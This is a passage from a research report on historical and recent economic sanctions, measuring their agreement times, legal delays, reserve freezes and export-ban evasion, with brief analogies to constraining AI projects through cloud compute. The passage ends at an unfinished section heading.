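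The white-minority government of Southern Rhodesia, a British colony, declared independence on 11 November 1965. Within nine days the Security Council had appealed to all states to break off economic relations, but the appeal was not binding. *Resolution 232* (1966) imposed the first binding trade bans on 16 December 1966, 400 days after the declaration. They covered some Rhodesian exports, including chrome, tobacco and copper, and supplies of arms, vehicles and oil to Rhodesia. On 29 May 1968, 930 days after the declaration, the Council noted in *Resolution 253* (1968) that its measures had failed to end the rebellion, and extended them to nearly all trade. Both resolutions took effect immediately, so the delay came entirely from reaching agreement.

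The League of Nations, the UN's predecessor, took 46 days to put sanctions in force against Italy after it invaded Ethiopia on 3 October 1935. The League met on 5 October, according to *A History of Early Twentieth Century Ethiopia*. On 11 October it ruled against Italy by fifty votes to one, with three abstentions, and set up a committee on sanctions. By about 20 October the committee had approved a boycott of Italian goods and an embargo on key exports to Italy, according to a newspaper report, *Embargo on Key Products to Italy*. On 2 November the committee chose 18 November as the starting date, according to another report, *Sanctions Date*. EBSCO's *League of Nations Applies Economic Sanctions Against Italy* dates the sanctions to 11 October, more than five weeks before any of them applied.

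After Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, EU leaders took until 31 May to agree in principle to ban seaborne Russian oil, TradeWinds reported. The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2022/879* (2022) followed on 3 June. The ban formally began the next day, but buyers could carry out existing contracts and make one-off purchases until 5 December for crude and 5 February 2023 for refined products.

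Britain froze the assets of Rosneft and Lukoil, Russia's biggest oil producers, on 15 October 2025, and the United States followed on 22 October. Licences from OFAC, the US Treasury's sanctions office, gave firms until 21 November to wind down their dealings, according to OFAC's *Russian Harmful Foreign Activities Sanctions Regulations* (2026). Britain allowed until 28 November, according to McDermott's *US, UK, and EU launch sanctions on Russia's oil giants*. Agreement time is hard to define here because it depends on the starting point. The American decision took over three and a half years from the invasion of Ukraine, but the delay would be much shorter if counted from the failure of peace talks. The US Treasury justified the decision by Russia's lack of commitment to those talks, and Bloomberg's *US Sanctions Rosneft and Lukoil in Push For Ukraine Talks* (2025) calls it a U-turn by President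 Trump, who had held off on major sanctions.

| Measure | Prompting event | Formal decision | Main ban applies | Agreement time | Legal delay | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, nearly all trade | 2 Aug 1990 | 6 Aug 1990 | 6 Aug 1990 | 4 days | 0 days | UN Security Council |
| Italy, selected trade | 3 Oct 1935 | 2 Nov 1935 | 18 Nov 1935 | 30 days | 16 days | *A History of Early Twentieth Century Ethiopia*; *Sanctions Date* |
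| EU ban on Russian crude | 24 Feb 2022 | 3 Jun 2022 | 5 Dec 2022 | 99 days | 185 days | Council of the European Union |
| EU ban on Russian refined products | 24 Feb 2022 | 3 Jun 2022 | 5 Feb 2023 | 99 days | 247 days | Council of the European Union |
| Rhodesia, listed goods | 11 Nov 1965 | 16 Dec 1966 | 16 Dec 1966 | 400 days | 0 days | UN Security Council |
| Rhodesia, nearly all trade | 11 Nov 1965 | 29 May 1968 | 29 May 1968 | 930 days | 0 days | UN Security Council |
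| US sanctions on Rosneft and Lukoil | 24 Feb 2022 (disputable) | 22 Oct 2025 | 21 Nov 2025 | 1,336 days | 30 days | OFAC |

The time coalitions take to agree on a sanction varies far more than the legal delay in applying it. The crude ban began to apply 284 days after the invasion. In that time, an AI project that doubles its abilities every four months would double them more than twice.

### Vetoes and exemptions

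Vetoes slow the UN as well as the EU, since any of the Security Council's five permanent members can block a resolution. France and the Soviet Union, both permanent members, abstained on the 1966 sanctions against Rhodesia, which passed by 11 votes to none.

A coalition can win over a reluctant member by exempting it. The EU left pipeline oil out of its ban at Hungary's request, according to Agence Europe's *EU sanctions on Russian oil ships enter into force* (2022). That exemption lasts until the Council decides otherwise, so the regulation set no date for the ban to apply to every member and every route. Bulgaria could allow existing contracts for seaborne oil to run until 31 December 2024, 942 days after the regulation. Croatia got until the end of 2023 for one refinery feedstock, and Czechia until 5 December 2023 for fuels that its neighbours refined from pipeline oil.

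The Council said it granted these exemptions because landlocked members had no good short-term alternative to the pipeline. That may well be true, but a member that only wanted cheap oil would give the same reason. In either case, the coalition accepted more leakage in return for an earlier agreement.

The League had similar trouble in 1935. Austria and Hungary refused to take part, and the committee could only forbid them to profiteer. Time's *The League Sanctions* describes a member that objected to any reading of the sanctions that would stop it buying warships from Italy. At the end of October, Britain still expected more small states to ask for special treatment, according to the newspaper report *Application of Sanctions*.

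The League's sanctions also left out oil, coal and iron. According to the report *Oil Sanctions*, cabinet discussion of an embargo on them began only on 27 November, nine days after the other sanctions took effect. The British and French foreign ministries didn't want an oil sanction, and *Anglo-French Diplomacy, and the Initial Italo-Ethiopian Campaign of 1935-6* describes their work on a compromise peace that would make one unnecessary. The British foreign secretary, Samuel Hoare, went to Paris on 7 December to finish it. The League never adopted the oil sanction, and lifted the others in July 1936. The omission may have mattered less than people often suppose. A working paper, *1935 sanctions against Italy*, uses an industrial census to examine Italy's coal consumption, and concludes that Italian industry would have survived a League embargo.

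### Wind-down periods

Most wind-down periods protect firms in the countries imposing the sanctions. A refinery that has contracted for six months of Russian crude needs time to find another grade that suits its equipment, and a bank with a half-finished transaction needs a lawful way to finish it. Foreign buyers of Iranian oil and suppliers of the Chinese company Huawei also got grace periods.

How much a wind-down helps the target depends on its terms. The EU's rules covered only existing contracts made before 4 June 2022, but they also let anyone make one-off purchases until the deadline, with no limit on the amount. Buyers could therefore stock up, and Russia could keep earning from sales for half a year. The EU could have set a limit, as it did for Czechia, whose imports under its exemption couldn't exceed their average over the previous five years. South Africa had proposed a similar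 limit in 1935, according to the newspaper report *Effective Sanctions*. League members would export no more to non-members than their average in past years, so that non-members would have no surplus to resell to Italy.

The American licence for Rosneft and Lukoil had stricter terms. Firms had 30 days to finish their transactions, but they had to pay any money due to the two companies into blocked accounts, so the companies lost access to those payments at once. A sender can therefore give its own firms time to wind down their dealings without funding the target in the meantime.

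According to K2 Integrity, the United States and Britain extended the wind-down by 45 days, to 19 January 2023, for Russian oil loaded before the Western price cap began on 5 December 2022.

### Guidance and licences that keep being renewed

Even after a rule takes effect, banks and shippers may not know what it covers. The EU followed its oil ban with a *Notice to operators* (2022) explaining the import rules. OFAC was still revising the Lukoil guidance in its *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) in September 2026, almost 11 months after the sanctions. The guidance explains the difference between two licences for Lukoil's foreign businesses, one of which OFAC issued to avoid harming customers at the company's filling stations.

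The other licence lets buyers negotiate for Lukoil's foreign arm while its operations continue. OFAC issued it on 14 November 2025 for 29 days. By September 2026 OFAC had revised it ten times (*General License No. 131J*, 2026), and in November it extended the licence again to 19 December (РИА Новости), which will bring its total length to 400 days. The sale may simply be difficult, since any contract needs separate approval from OFAC. An exemption for the Caspian pipeline and Tengizchevroil, a Kazakh oil venture partly owned by Chevron, has no end date, according to Steptoe's *US Targets Rosneft and Lukoil in First Russia Sanctions Action Under Trump*. The general wind-down licence expired on schedule, so the table's 30 days are right for most dealings with the two companies, but not for these parts of their business.

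A sender may also suspend a ban when its own side runs short of the banned goods. On 12 March 2026, after war in the Middle East had disrupted oil supplies, OFAC gave 30 days' permission to sell Russian oil already aboard ships (Cleary Trade Watch, *OFAC Issues Temporary Reprieve for Certain Russian Origin Crude Oil Shipments*, 2026). The government extended the permission twice (Space War, *Treasury chief says US may issue country-specific sanction waivers for oil*), and it lapsed on 17 June (The Moscow Times, *White House Allows Russian Oil Sanctions Waiver to Expire for Third Time*, 2026). In October OFAC went further with *General License No. 135* (2026), which allows trade in Russian diesel, including imports into the United States, until April 2027.

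Legal delay gives opponents of a sanction time to undo it. YAC News, a small outlet, reported in *Trump neutralises US Russia sanctions law* (2026) that Trump waived the main penalties in a new Russia sanctions law 28 days after signing it and two days before enforcement was due.

### Over-compliance

Firms sometimes stop dealing with a target before the law requires it, or stop trade that the law still allows. This is called over-compliance, and it includes the self-sanctioning of companies that left Russia in early 2022.

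Banks that refuse deals their lawyers think are probably legal usually do so because the possible penalty is far larger than the profit. Suppose a bank would earn $20,000 for financing a cargo but sees one chance in a thousand that the deal will cost it dollar business worth $1 billion. The expected loss is $1 million, so it refuses. Goodwin's *Crude Awakening* (2025) warns that foreign firms dealing with Rosneft or Lukoil risk sanctions themselves, and that banks may avoid anyone who does business with either company. The risk is greater because the US sanctions also cover every entity in which the two companies own at least half, even if it isn't on the official list, as Global Sanctions' *US sanctions major Russian oil companies* (2025) explains. A bank that can't trace a customer's owners may find it cheaper to turn the customer away.

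Guidance therefore helps firms carry out a ban correctly, but it also shows them which trade is still safe, and some will resume it. A sender in a hurry might prefer to leave the rules vague for a while, although this would also stop food, medicine and other trade it meant to allow. Vague rules would mainly deter firms that have something to lose. A middleman with no American customers or bank accounts has much less reason to do more than the rules require, and may gain business when more cautious firms leave.

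### Does a sense of emergency explain the fast cases?

The response to Iraq's invasion of Kuwait suggests that governments can act within days when they all feel threatened. The main trade ban applied 4 days after that invasion, but it took 46 days after Italy's invasion and 284 days after Russia's. The League also had plenty of warning, because there had been a border clash ten months before Italy invaded.

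The response to Russia is the most useful comparison, because the emergency was the same for every measure. In *The sanctions against Russia went from toothless to devastating overnight*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2022) lists American limits on technology exports on the day of the invasion and a joint freeze of most of the central bank's reserves four days later. The EU joined that freeze, but it took 99 days from the invasion to agree on an oil ban and another 185 to stop buying most Russian crude. This fits Itskhoki and Ribakova's explanation that delays come from the cost of sanctions to the countries imposing them.

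Cost doesn't explain Iraq, though. The Security Council took only four days to embargo all the oil of two major exporters. Perhaps the shock of the invasion outweighed the cost, or perhaps no permanent member had enough at stake in Iraq to use its veto. Rhodesia fits the second explanation a little better. The Council treated the matter as urgent, passing a resolution the day after the declaration of independence, but took over a year to agree on binding trade bans. The United Nations University's *Cases of Practice* records complaints that Western countries and others were undermining even those bans. There are too few cases to separate the effects of urgency, cost and vetoes. Urgency probably helps, but it doesn't reliably produce a fast embargo on something the senders need.

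### Sanctions that never came

The table includes only measures that senders eventually adopted, which makes coalitions look faster than they are. It leaves out measures that were not adopted, such as the oil sanction on Italy and, in 2022, an EU ban on Russian gas. It also leaves out cases in which a Security Council veto protected the target. The earlier study of UN sanctions found 13 of these.

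Suppose there are ten crises in which a coalition considers an embargo. In five of them it agrees after 10, 30, 60, 90 and 110 days, and in the other five it never does. A table of only the adopted embargoes would show a median agreement time of 60 days. But at the start of an eleventh crisis, nobody knows whether the coalition will agree, and on this record the chance that it does so within 60 days is only three in ten.

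The seven rows are also well-known cases rather than a random sample, and they leave out warnings before the prompting event, when a target may already be stockpiling. They are dated by international decisions or, for Rosneft and Lukoil, by one government's orders. The League and the UN relied on each member to enforce their bans at its own ports and banks, and a member could act late or not at all, so the zeros in the legal-delay column are minimums.

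## Market data: the 2022 freeze of Russia's central-bank reserves

A central bank keeps foreign currency so that it can buy its own currency when others rush to sell it, or pay for imports when export income falls short. Russia had about $640 billion of such reserves when it invaded Ukraine in February 2022. The United States, the EU and their allies froze about $300 billion of them within days. Daily prices and the central bank's own statements make this one of the easiest sanctions for which to establish when the effects began.

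### From Thursday to Monday

The invasion began on Thursday, 24 February. *Statement by Bank of Russia Governor Elvira Nabiullina* (2022) says that the central bank sold $1 billion of foreign currency that day to support the rouble, and a smaller amount on Friday.

On Saturday the European Commission and six governments promised to act "within the coming days" to stop the central bank from using its reserves. They also promised to cut selected Russian banks off from SWIFT, the messaging system that banks use for cross-border payments. On Monday, 28 February, Canada banned its financial institutions from any dealings with the central bank, with immediate effect, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada and G7 partners prohibit Russian Central Bank transactions* (2022). The UK government announced its own measure in coordination with the United States and the EU.

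The rouble fell as far as 119.50 to the dollar in Moscow that Monday, 30% below Friday's close, according to AKIpress' *Russian central bank hikes key rate to 20%* (2022). The central bank raised its policy rate from 9.5% to 20% so that banks would pay enough interest to make up for inflation and the falling rouble, according to Interfax's *CBR hikes key rate to 20% to reduce depreciation, inflation risks* (2022). Russians were withdrawing so much cash that the banks ran short of it. The government ordered exporters to sell 80% of their foreign earnings for roubles, and the central bank stopped foreigners from selling Russian securities. By 18 March, the banks had enough liquidity again, according to Nabiullina, after central bank support had peaked at ten trillion roubles.

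Her statement of 28 February also shows when the sanction took effect. She said the central bank had sold no foreign currency that day because of the restrictions on its dollars and euros. The freeze was meant to stop those sales, which fell from $1 billion on Thursday to nothing on Monday. The freeze therefore began to bind two days after it was announced and four days after the invasion.

The fall in the rouble is weaker evidence. Between Friday's close and Monday's low, traders also learned about the SWIFT measure, and the war entered its fifth day, so the whole 30% fall can't be attributed to the freeze. Once the controls stopped foreigners from selling their Russian shares and bonds, prices no longer reflected how much they wanted to sell.

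### Why it took only two days

Most of the $300 billion was in bonds and deposits, which exist as entries in the books of other central banks and a few financial companies. The largest share was at Euroclear, a Belgian company that holds securities for banks and governments and records who owns them. As the bonds mature, the repayments accumulate there as cash. Euroclear's *Results for the first half year ended 30 June 2026* (2026) put sanctioned Russian assets at €202 billion, out of a balance sheet of €241 billion at Euroclear Bank.

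Euroclear could enforce the freeze just by refusing its customer's instructions, without intercepting shipments or tracking down middlemen, so the delivery delay was zero. Stock cover was also zero, because the freeze applied to the stock Russia would otherwise have drawn on. According to the Canadian announcement, a central bank needs someone to trade with to make use of its foreign reserves, and the ban took away Russia's trading partners.

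The timing also helped, because Saturday's announcement gave Russia two days' notice while banks and securities markets were closed for the weekend. With a wind-down period like the six months in the EU's oil ban, Russia could have moved much of the money out of reach.

After the sanctions of 2014, Russia's central bank cut its dollar holdings and bought gold and yuan. At the start of 2022, gold made up a little over a fifth of its reserves and yuan about a sixth. Together they were worth some $250 billion, most of what escaped the freeze. The gold was in vaults in Russia, where no foreign government could freeze it. But neither asset was much help when panicked people wanted dollars and euros, and gold is hard to sell when the usual buyers are afraid of sanctions. The central bank had also put about a third of its reserves into euros, which would have protected that share if the United States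 had acted alone, but the EU joined the freeze.

An AI project's closest equivalent to a Euroclear account is probably computing power rented from a cloud company, which can cut off a customer just as quickly. Chips in the project's own building are more like the gold in Moscow, because no outside company holds them.

### Why the rouble recovered

Itskhoki and Mukhin (2025) report in *Sanctions and the Exchange Rate* that the price of a dollar in roubles rose by about half after the invasion, returned to its pre-war level a few weeks later, and kept falling until the rouble was 30% stronger in June than before the invasion. The rouble then slowly weakened to about 20% below its pre-war value. Governments were adding sanctions throughout. In the spring of 2022, some observers concluded that the sanctions weren't working, and others that Russia's controls had made the exchange rate meaningless.

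Itskhoki and Mukhin reject both conclusions. In their model, Russians can't easily borrow or invest abroad, so the exchange rate has to balance the dollars coming into the country with the dollars people there want. Dollars come in from exports and sales of reserves. People want them to buy imports or to save.

In the first weeks, the rouble's exchange rate depended mainly on demand for foreign currency as savings. Russian households added about $20 billion to their holdings of foreign cash in February and March, and foreign investors pulled about $100 billion out of Russian bond and equity funds. After that, trade had the larger effect. Export income rose from $35 billion a month before the war to $50 billion a month between February and June, because energy prices had jumped. Imports fell from $30 billion a month to $17 billion in April, as sanctions and departing companies cut off supplies.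 The monthly surplus grew from $5 billion to about $33 billion, which brought in far more dollars than importers could use. The rouble rose partly because Russians couldn't buy what they wanted abroad.

The controls also supported the rouble. In March and April the central bank charged a fee for buying foreign currency and banned people from withdrawing their foreign-currency deposits. This made the exchange rate a poor measure of what savers would have paid for a dollar. But importers still had to pay that rate, so Itskhoki and Mukhin are right that it still affected how much Russia bought from abroad.

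The freeze on its own explains little of the rouble's fall. In the model, it weakens the currency permanently, but by only 3%. The frozen assets were worth about a year's exports, so at an interest rate of about 4% a year, losing them costs Russia the equivalent of 4% of its export income every year. The indirect effect was probably much larger, because the central bank couldn't use those reserves against the panic. In the model, the rouble falls about 10% further without the limited sales that the bank did manage.

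The stock formula, T = S / (d − r), shows why Russia could do without the frozen money. T is how many months the reserves last, S is the reserves, d is monthly spending on imports and r is monthly income from exports. Russia was earning more from exports than it spent on imports, so paying for imports alone would never have used up its remaining reserves. At April's pace, it could have accumulated another $300 billion in about nine months if none of the surplus had left the country. If its exports had stopped while imports stayed at $30 billion a month, the remaining $340 billion would have lasted 11 months at most. Freezing reserves matters only if something else forces the target to draw on them.

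Itskhoki and Mukhin suspect that the choice of sanctions saved Russia from a full currency and banking crisis, because governments restricted its imports while high energy prices were raising its export income. They also credit the budget surplus, the steep rise in interest rates, the controls, and the fact that Russians didn't write domestic contracts in dollars. They can't say how much each of these contributed, or whether sanctions aimed at export income would have caused such a crisis.

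The model deserves to be taken seriously because its 2022 version, which used scarce early data and was not fitted to the exchange rate, correctly predicted that the rouble would return to its pre-war level around February 2023. It missed the swings around the Wagner mutiny that summer. The share of the rouble's fall due to each cause is less certain, because the later version counts as panic whatever the other causes leave unexplained. The size of that remainder does fit separate data on capital flight and on interest rates for euro deposits in Russia.

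### What the rouble could not show

In April 2022, when the shortage of foreign goods was at its worst, imports were 43% below their pre-war level, but the rouble had recovered to about where it was before the war. The exchange rate was therefore a misleading measure of the sanctions' effect.

The theory that Iacoviello cites predicts this pattern. Itskhoki and Mukhin show that sanctions on exports and sanctions on imports can do the same damage but move the currency in opposite directions. Lorenzoni and Werning, in *A Minimalist Model for the Ruble During the Russian Invasion of Ukraine*, also call the exchange rate an inadequate signal of whether sanctions work. *Sanctions and the Exchange Rate in Time* finds that import restrictions, embargoes and asset freezes in other historical cases moved currencies much as the theory predicts, so the problem isn't limited to Russia.

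A falling currency can help the target's government for a while. Russia earns dollars from its exports and pays its soldiers in roubles, so the rouble's fall raised state revenue by 12% at first. In real terms, the gain had disappeared by April.

Traders who sold roubles on 28 February were already guessing at years of lost trade, but a factory with six months of imported parts in stock could produce as much the next day as it had the week before. Itskhoki and Mukhin estimate how much the sanctions reduced Russian consumption up to September 2024. They attribute a loss of 7% to import sanctions, 1.8% to export sanctions, and only 0.6% to the freeze together with other changes in reserves. The freeze was the fastest sanction, but it accounted for only about a sixteenth of the total loss. Spread over all future years, that total equals a permanent loss of 0.9%. Their model leaves out the goods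 that households and firms already had in stock, and they warn that the real losses probably came later and more gradually than it shows.

### Forecasts and results

In April 2022 the International Monetary Fund predicted that Russian GDP would fall by 8.5% that year. *Russia's economic contraction last year mitigated by government spending* (2023), from BOFIT, the Bank of Finland's research institute on emerging economies, describes how expectations then improved and says that the first official GDP figure for 2022 surprised nearly everybody. Re: Russia and Interfax (2025) report that Russia's statistics office, Rosstat, has since revised that figure several times.

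| Date | Forecast or estimate | Change in GDP in 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| April 2022 | International Monetary Fund | −8.5% |
| November 2022 | Average forecast of investment banks | −4.2% |
| November 2022 | Russian central bank | −3.3% |
| February 2023 | Russian central bank | −2.5% |
| February 2023 | Rosstat, first estimate | −2.1% |
| By 2024 | Rosstat, revised | −1.2% |
| February 2025 | Rosstat, revised again | −1.4% |

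Even in November, the banks expected a fall twice as large as Rosstat's first estimate. The April forecast came soon after a currency crash, and forecasters probably expected the financial crisis that usually follows one. BOFIT cites government spending as one reason the fall was so mild.

The economy then grew quickly. Rosstat raised its figure for 2023 growth from 3.6% to 4.1% and put 2024 growth at 4.3%, according to Interfax's *Rosstat confirms preliminary estimate of 1.4% GDP growth for Russia in Q1* (2025). Growth slowed to 1.0% in 2025, as Interfax's *Rosstat confirms estimate that Russia's GDP grew 1.0% in 2025* (2026) reports. By these figures, GDP in 2025 was about 8% above its 2021 level.

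The reliability of Russia's GDP figures is disputed. Re: Russia notes that since 2017 Rosstat has answered to the ministry responsible for economic growth, and that its revisions have grown from fractions of a percentage point to as much as 1% of GDP. Errors of that size would not turn a fall of 1.4% into one of 8.5%. A bigger problem is that GDP counts a tank as output when the factory finishes it, even if Ukrainian forces destroy it a month later. *Council Regulation (EU) 2025/2600* attributes most of Russia's growth since 2022 to military spending, so civilians may have been getting poorer while GDP rose.

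By 2025, three years after the freeze, too much else had happened for the slowdown in GDP growth to reveal a delayed effect of the sanctions, let alone of the freeze itself. The Council, which has an interest in showing that the sanctions work, mentions renewed sanctions among Russia's budget problems, but it also blames lower oil prices, high inflation and high interest rates. BOFIT (2026) says that the economy was running into the limits of its capacity. The International Monetary Fund expects growth of 0.9% in both 2026 and 2027, according to Meduza's *IMF lowers forecast for Russia’s economic growth* (2026), with high energy prices helping Russia and Ukrainian strikes on its oil facilities hurting it.

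### The assets since 2022

Russia still can't use its frozen reserves. At the end of September 2026 Euroclear held €204 billion of sanctioned Russian assets, according to RIA Novosti's *Euroclear на конец сентября хранил 204 миллиарда евро российских активов* (2026). But for almost four years EU members had to renew the freeze unanimously every six months, so any one of them could have let it lapse, and Euroclear could then have released the assets as quickly as it had blocked them.

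The EU closed this gap on 12 December 2025 with an emergency regulation that bans any transfer of the assets to Russia. Global Sanctions' *Russian Central Bank begins EU Court challenge to regulation freezing its assets* (2026) explains that the regulation needed only a majority vote. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) notes that the assets will stay blocked even if the ordinary sanctions lapse. Before the ban can end, Russia must stop the war, pay Ukraine reparations and no longer pose a serious risk to the EU's economy.

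The central bank is challenging the regulation in the EU's court. It also sued Euroclear in Moscow, where a court awarded it more than $250 billion in May 2026 and another court rejected Euroclear's appeal in July. Euroclear doesn't recognise the Russian courts' authority and has sued in Belgium to block the ruling, according to The Moscow Times' *Euroclear Sues Russian Central Bank in Belgian Court* (2026).

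Governments have found it much harder to agree on using the money than on freezing it. They do take part of the income from the assets, which earned €5 billion of interest in 2025, according to Belga's *Interest income on frozen Russian assets at Euroclear falls*. By mid-2026 Euroclear had paid the EU about €6.6 billion in total from such profits. EU leaders also debated using the assets themselves to help Ukraine, but Belgium's prime minister objected, and the EU borrowed €90 billion on the markets instead. Four member countries revived the idea in August 2026, according to Euronews' *Four EU countries renew push to use Russian assets to support Ukraine* (2026). A summit on 27 November ended without agreement on a further €45 billion loan to Ukraine, and according to Eyal (2026), in *Fractured EU leaves Ukraine hanging as $64b loan talks stall*, the use of the Russian assets is still in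 dispute.

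## Customs records: the 2022 export bans on Russia

The reserve freeze worked quickly because a few financial companies could refuse Russia's instructions, but the export bans of 2022 had to stop thousands of firms from selling goods that Russia might also buy from someone else. *Trade Sanctions* (Egorov, Korovkin and colleagues, 2025) lists about 72,000 banned combinations of product and supplying country. By mid-2024 the bans covered trade that had made up 36% of Russia's imports before the war.

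### Measuring trade that the target hides

Russia stopped publishing detailed trade figures soon after the invasion, but researchers can estimate its imports by adding up its partners' records of exports to Russia, known as mirror statistics. Simola (2022), in *Russian foreign trade after four months of war in Ukraine*, used the records of 17 economies, counting the EU as one, which had supplied 85% of Russia's goods imports in 2021. Between 2015 and 2021 this total closely tracked the official Russian figures (a correlation of 0.97), which is a good reason to trust it for 2022.

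Some errors in mirror statistics matter little. Exporters usually leave freight and insurance out of the price they record, while importers include them, so the two totals differ by a fairly steady amount. Missing countries are a bigger problem. *Russian CHP Imports Tracker* (Risinger, Talalaievskyi and Hilgenstock, 2026) reports that the United Arab Emirates supplied about 5% of Russia's most sensitive imports in 2023 but publishes no figures by product. Governments that fear sanctions also have a reason to hide their trade with Russia. Exporters' records give only the declared destination, so a truckload of car parts declared for Kyrgyzstan counts as a Kyrgyz import even if the driver unloads it in Moscow.

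The alternative is Russia's own customs records of individual shipments, which researchers have obtained through the end of 2023. Egorov and colleagues found that these records closely matched the totals reported by Russia's trading partners. The records omit much of the trade within Russia's customs union, the Eurasian Economic Union, and those leaked since 2023 are too incomplete to use. The evidence is therefore best for the first 22 months of the war.

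### The fall and the recovery

Russia's imports reached their lowest point in April 2022, about two months after the invasion. Estimates of the fall vary with the partners counted and the period used for comparison. The newsletter The Overshoot used 39 countries. An estimate by the economist Robin Brooks, reported in The Moscow Times (2022), used 20, and Bloomberg's *Russian Imports Steady After Initial Shock From Sanctions Fades* used only the five largest.

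| Month in 2022 | Russian imports | Compared with | Partners counted | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | −57% | Previous six months | 39 countries | The Overshoot |
| April | −50% | April 2021 | 20 countries | The Moscow Times |
| April | −43% | April 2021 | 5 largest | Bloomberg |
| May | −29% | May 2021 | 5 largest | Bloomberg |
| June | −38% | December to February | 17 economies | Simola |

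The June figure doesn't mean that imports fell again after May, because it covers more partners and uses a different baseline.

The bans caused only part of this fall. Exports to Russia from China and Vietnam, which had banned nothing, also dropped, according to BOFIT's *Russian imports plunge; value of exports remains high* (2022). Bruegel's *Russia’s huge trade surplus is not a sign of economic strength* points out that most of the sanctions did not take effect immediately, and that Russian companies had trouble paying foreign suppliers once their banks were under sanctions.

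In March 2022, according to Egorov and colleagues, Russia's monthly imports from countries that imposed sanctions fell from around $15 billion to just over $5 billion, and they kept declining slowly. Imports from all other countries fell from $12 billion to $8 billion, then recovered to around $15 billion, more than before the war.

### How much the bans did

Egorov and colleagues compared banned trade with similar trade that stayed legal, to separate the effect of the bans from everything else that happened in 2022. Suppose the EU bans exports of a certain pump to Russia and South Korea doesn't. If the war changes Russia's demand for pumps, sales from both should change. If Russians are having trouble buying anything from Europe, sales of legal European goods should also fall. The researchers subtracted both kinds of change and attributed the rest to the ban.

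By this measure, the bans reduced the trade they covered by 39% in the second quarter of 2022 and by about 78% in the last quarter of 2023. They began to work within weeks but took well over a year to reach their full effect.

Some of that delay was built into the sanctions, since most EU packages let firms complete existing contracts by a set date, sometimes in the following year. Two coalition members, South Korea and Taiwan, which are among the world's leading makers of microelectronics, were also still exporting meaningful amounts of sensitive goods to Russia in early 2023, according to *Russian CHP Imports Tracker* (Risinger and Hilgenstock, 2026). The EU's list of banned products closely matched Britain's but had little in common with Taiwan's.

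Meanwhile Russia found other routes. Egorov and colleagues studied ten places on good terms with Russia, including China, Turkey and Hong Kong. About four months after a ban, Russia's imports of the banned product from these places were clearly higher than they would otherwise have been, and by the end of 2023 they had at least tripled. Nearly all the increase came from goods made outside these places, mostly in the countries that had banned their sale to Russia.

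Russia's total imports of banned products were on average 27% lower than they would have been without the bans. Rerouting and new suppliers made up for about half of the loss.

### Rerouting through Central Asia and the Caucasus

Armenia, Kazakhstan and the Kyrgyz Republic are in a customs union with Russia, so goods can pass from them into Russia with few checks. *Lost in transit and other ways of working around trade sanctions* (Chupilkin, Javorcik and Plekhanov, 2024) compares monthly exports from the EU and Britain to these three countries with exports to the rest of the world, before and after the bans, for banned and unbanned goods. Exports of banned goods to the three countries rose by about 25 to 45% more than exports of other goods. The increase was visible by April 2022, and new routes took two to four months to set up.

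A second test compared what European countries recorded as exports to the three countries with what the three recorded as imports. The two figures had been close until 2021. In 2022 Europe recorded more than $2 billion of exports that the three countries did not record as imports, and the same happened in 2023. For one type of vehicle part, Armenia and the Kyrgyz Republic recorded 30% of the amount Europe reported sending them in 2022. Before then they had recorded between 89 and 110%. The most likely explanation is that the goods were sent through Russia by road or rail and stayed there, which saved the smuggler the cost of a round trip. About half of the suspicious trade seems to have disappeared in this way.

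This trade attracted a lot of attention, but it replaced only about 10% of the lost direct exports to Russia. It fully replaced them for some products, such as portable computers, but new sales from China and Turkey mattered more overall.

The EU restricted the transit of dual-use goods (those with both civilian and military uses) through Russia in February 2023, and of industrial goods that June. The missing trade in dual-use goods then declined somewhat relative to other goods. The EU took about a year to restrict a route that traders had opened in two to four months. It may have needed time to notice the rerouting, because trade statistics come out late and the evidence was circumstantial. Cost may have delayed action on oil, but it can hardly explain the delay here, since Brookings describes these exports as a rounding error for Germany and Italy.

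*Decision to leave* (Chupilkin, Javorcik and colleagues, 2024) tracked Russia's imports by trademark instead of country of origin. An American phone may come from a Chinese factory, so its country of origin doesn't show whether Russia is still getting Western technology. Direct sales of Western brands fell by about 70%. By 2023, middlemen in neutral countries had replaced roughly a fifth of the lost trade in industrial and dual-use goods. Brands from neutral countries replaced another 39% for industrial goods and 23% for dual-use goods, which left more than half of the lost dual-use trade unreplaced.

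The middlemen's share of Western-branded imports began to grow in the second month and levelled off only in mid-2023. The range of products on sale also recovered slowly. One American electronics brand had sold about 60 types of product in Russia before the war. That number fell to around 10, then rose above 40 by the end of 2022.

### Chips and other battlefield goods

The coalition keeps a list of 50 product codes covering the goods Russia's weapons industry needs most, including chips, ball bearings and machine tools. The sanctions team at the Kyiv School of Economics' KSE Institute has tracked trade in these goods with two methods, which gave very different results.

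*Challenges of Export Controls Enforcement* (Bilousova, Hilgenstock and colleagues, 2024) uses Russian customs records and an earlier list of 45 codes. Imports dipped sharply in mid-2022, but in the first ten months of 2023 they were $8.77 billion, only 10% below the level before the sanctions. Risinger and colleagues use partners' export records in the institute's 2026 trackers and find that imports fell by more than half for an extended period.

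The longer list may explain part of the gap, but Risinger and colleagues also acknowledge that their partner data undercount this trade, probably most for China and Hong Kong. The Russian records are the better guide for 2023. A sender that relied on partner data would have thought its bans were working much better than they were.

Direct shipments of chips to Russia from the countries that banned their export fell almost to zero, but Egorov and colleagues found that Russia's total semiconductor imports eventually reached about twice their 2021 value. Imports might have risen even more without the ban because of wartime demand, so this doesn't prove that the ban had no effect. But the same study found no significant fall in imports of a wider set of components used in weapons, relative to other goods.

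Russia also appears to have stocked up. Its imports of the most sensitive chips from the Netherlands, its main supplier, rose from about $20 million a month in 2021 to $63 million that December, two months before the invasion. Chupilkin and colleagues argue that the bans came with too little notice for stockpiling. That may be true of most private importers, but the Russian government knew it was planning to invade.

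Weapons output is the measure closest to what the bans were meant to reduce, and it rose. Ukrainian government estimates cited by Bilousova and colleagues put Russian missile production at about 50 a month in 2022, 100 in mid-2023 and 115 at the end of that year. Russia might have built even more without the bans, but nearly two years after they were announced, missile production had not measurably fallen.

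The parts were still mostly Western. Of about 2,800 foreign components that Ukrainian investigators had found in Russian weapons, 95% came from companies based in the coalition and 4% from Chinese companies. Russia may have bought some of them before 2022, but coalition companies' products also made up almost half of its battlefield imports in 2023. Bilousova and colleagues conclude that Russia had not found substitutes and that better enforcement could therefore still hurt it. They wrote to persuade governments to enforce the bans more strictly, but the evidence on components supports their conclusion.

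### Factories and airlines

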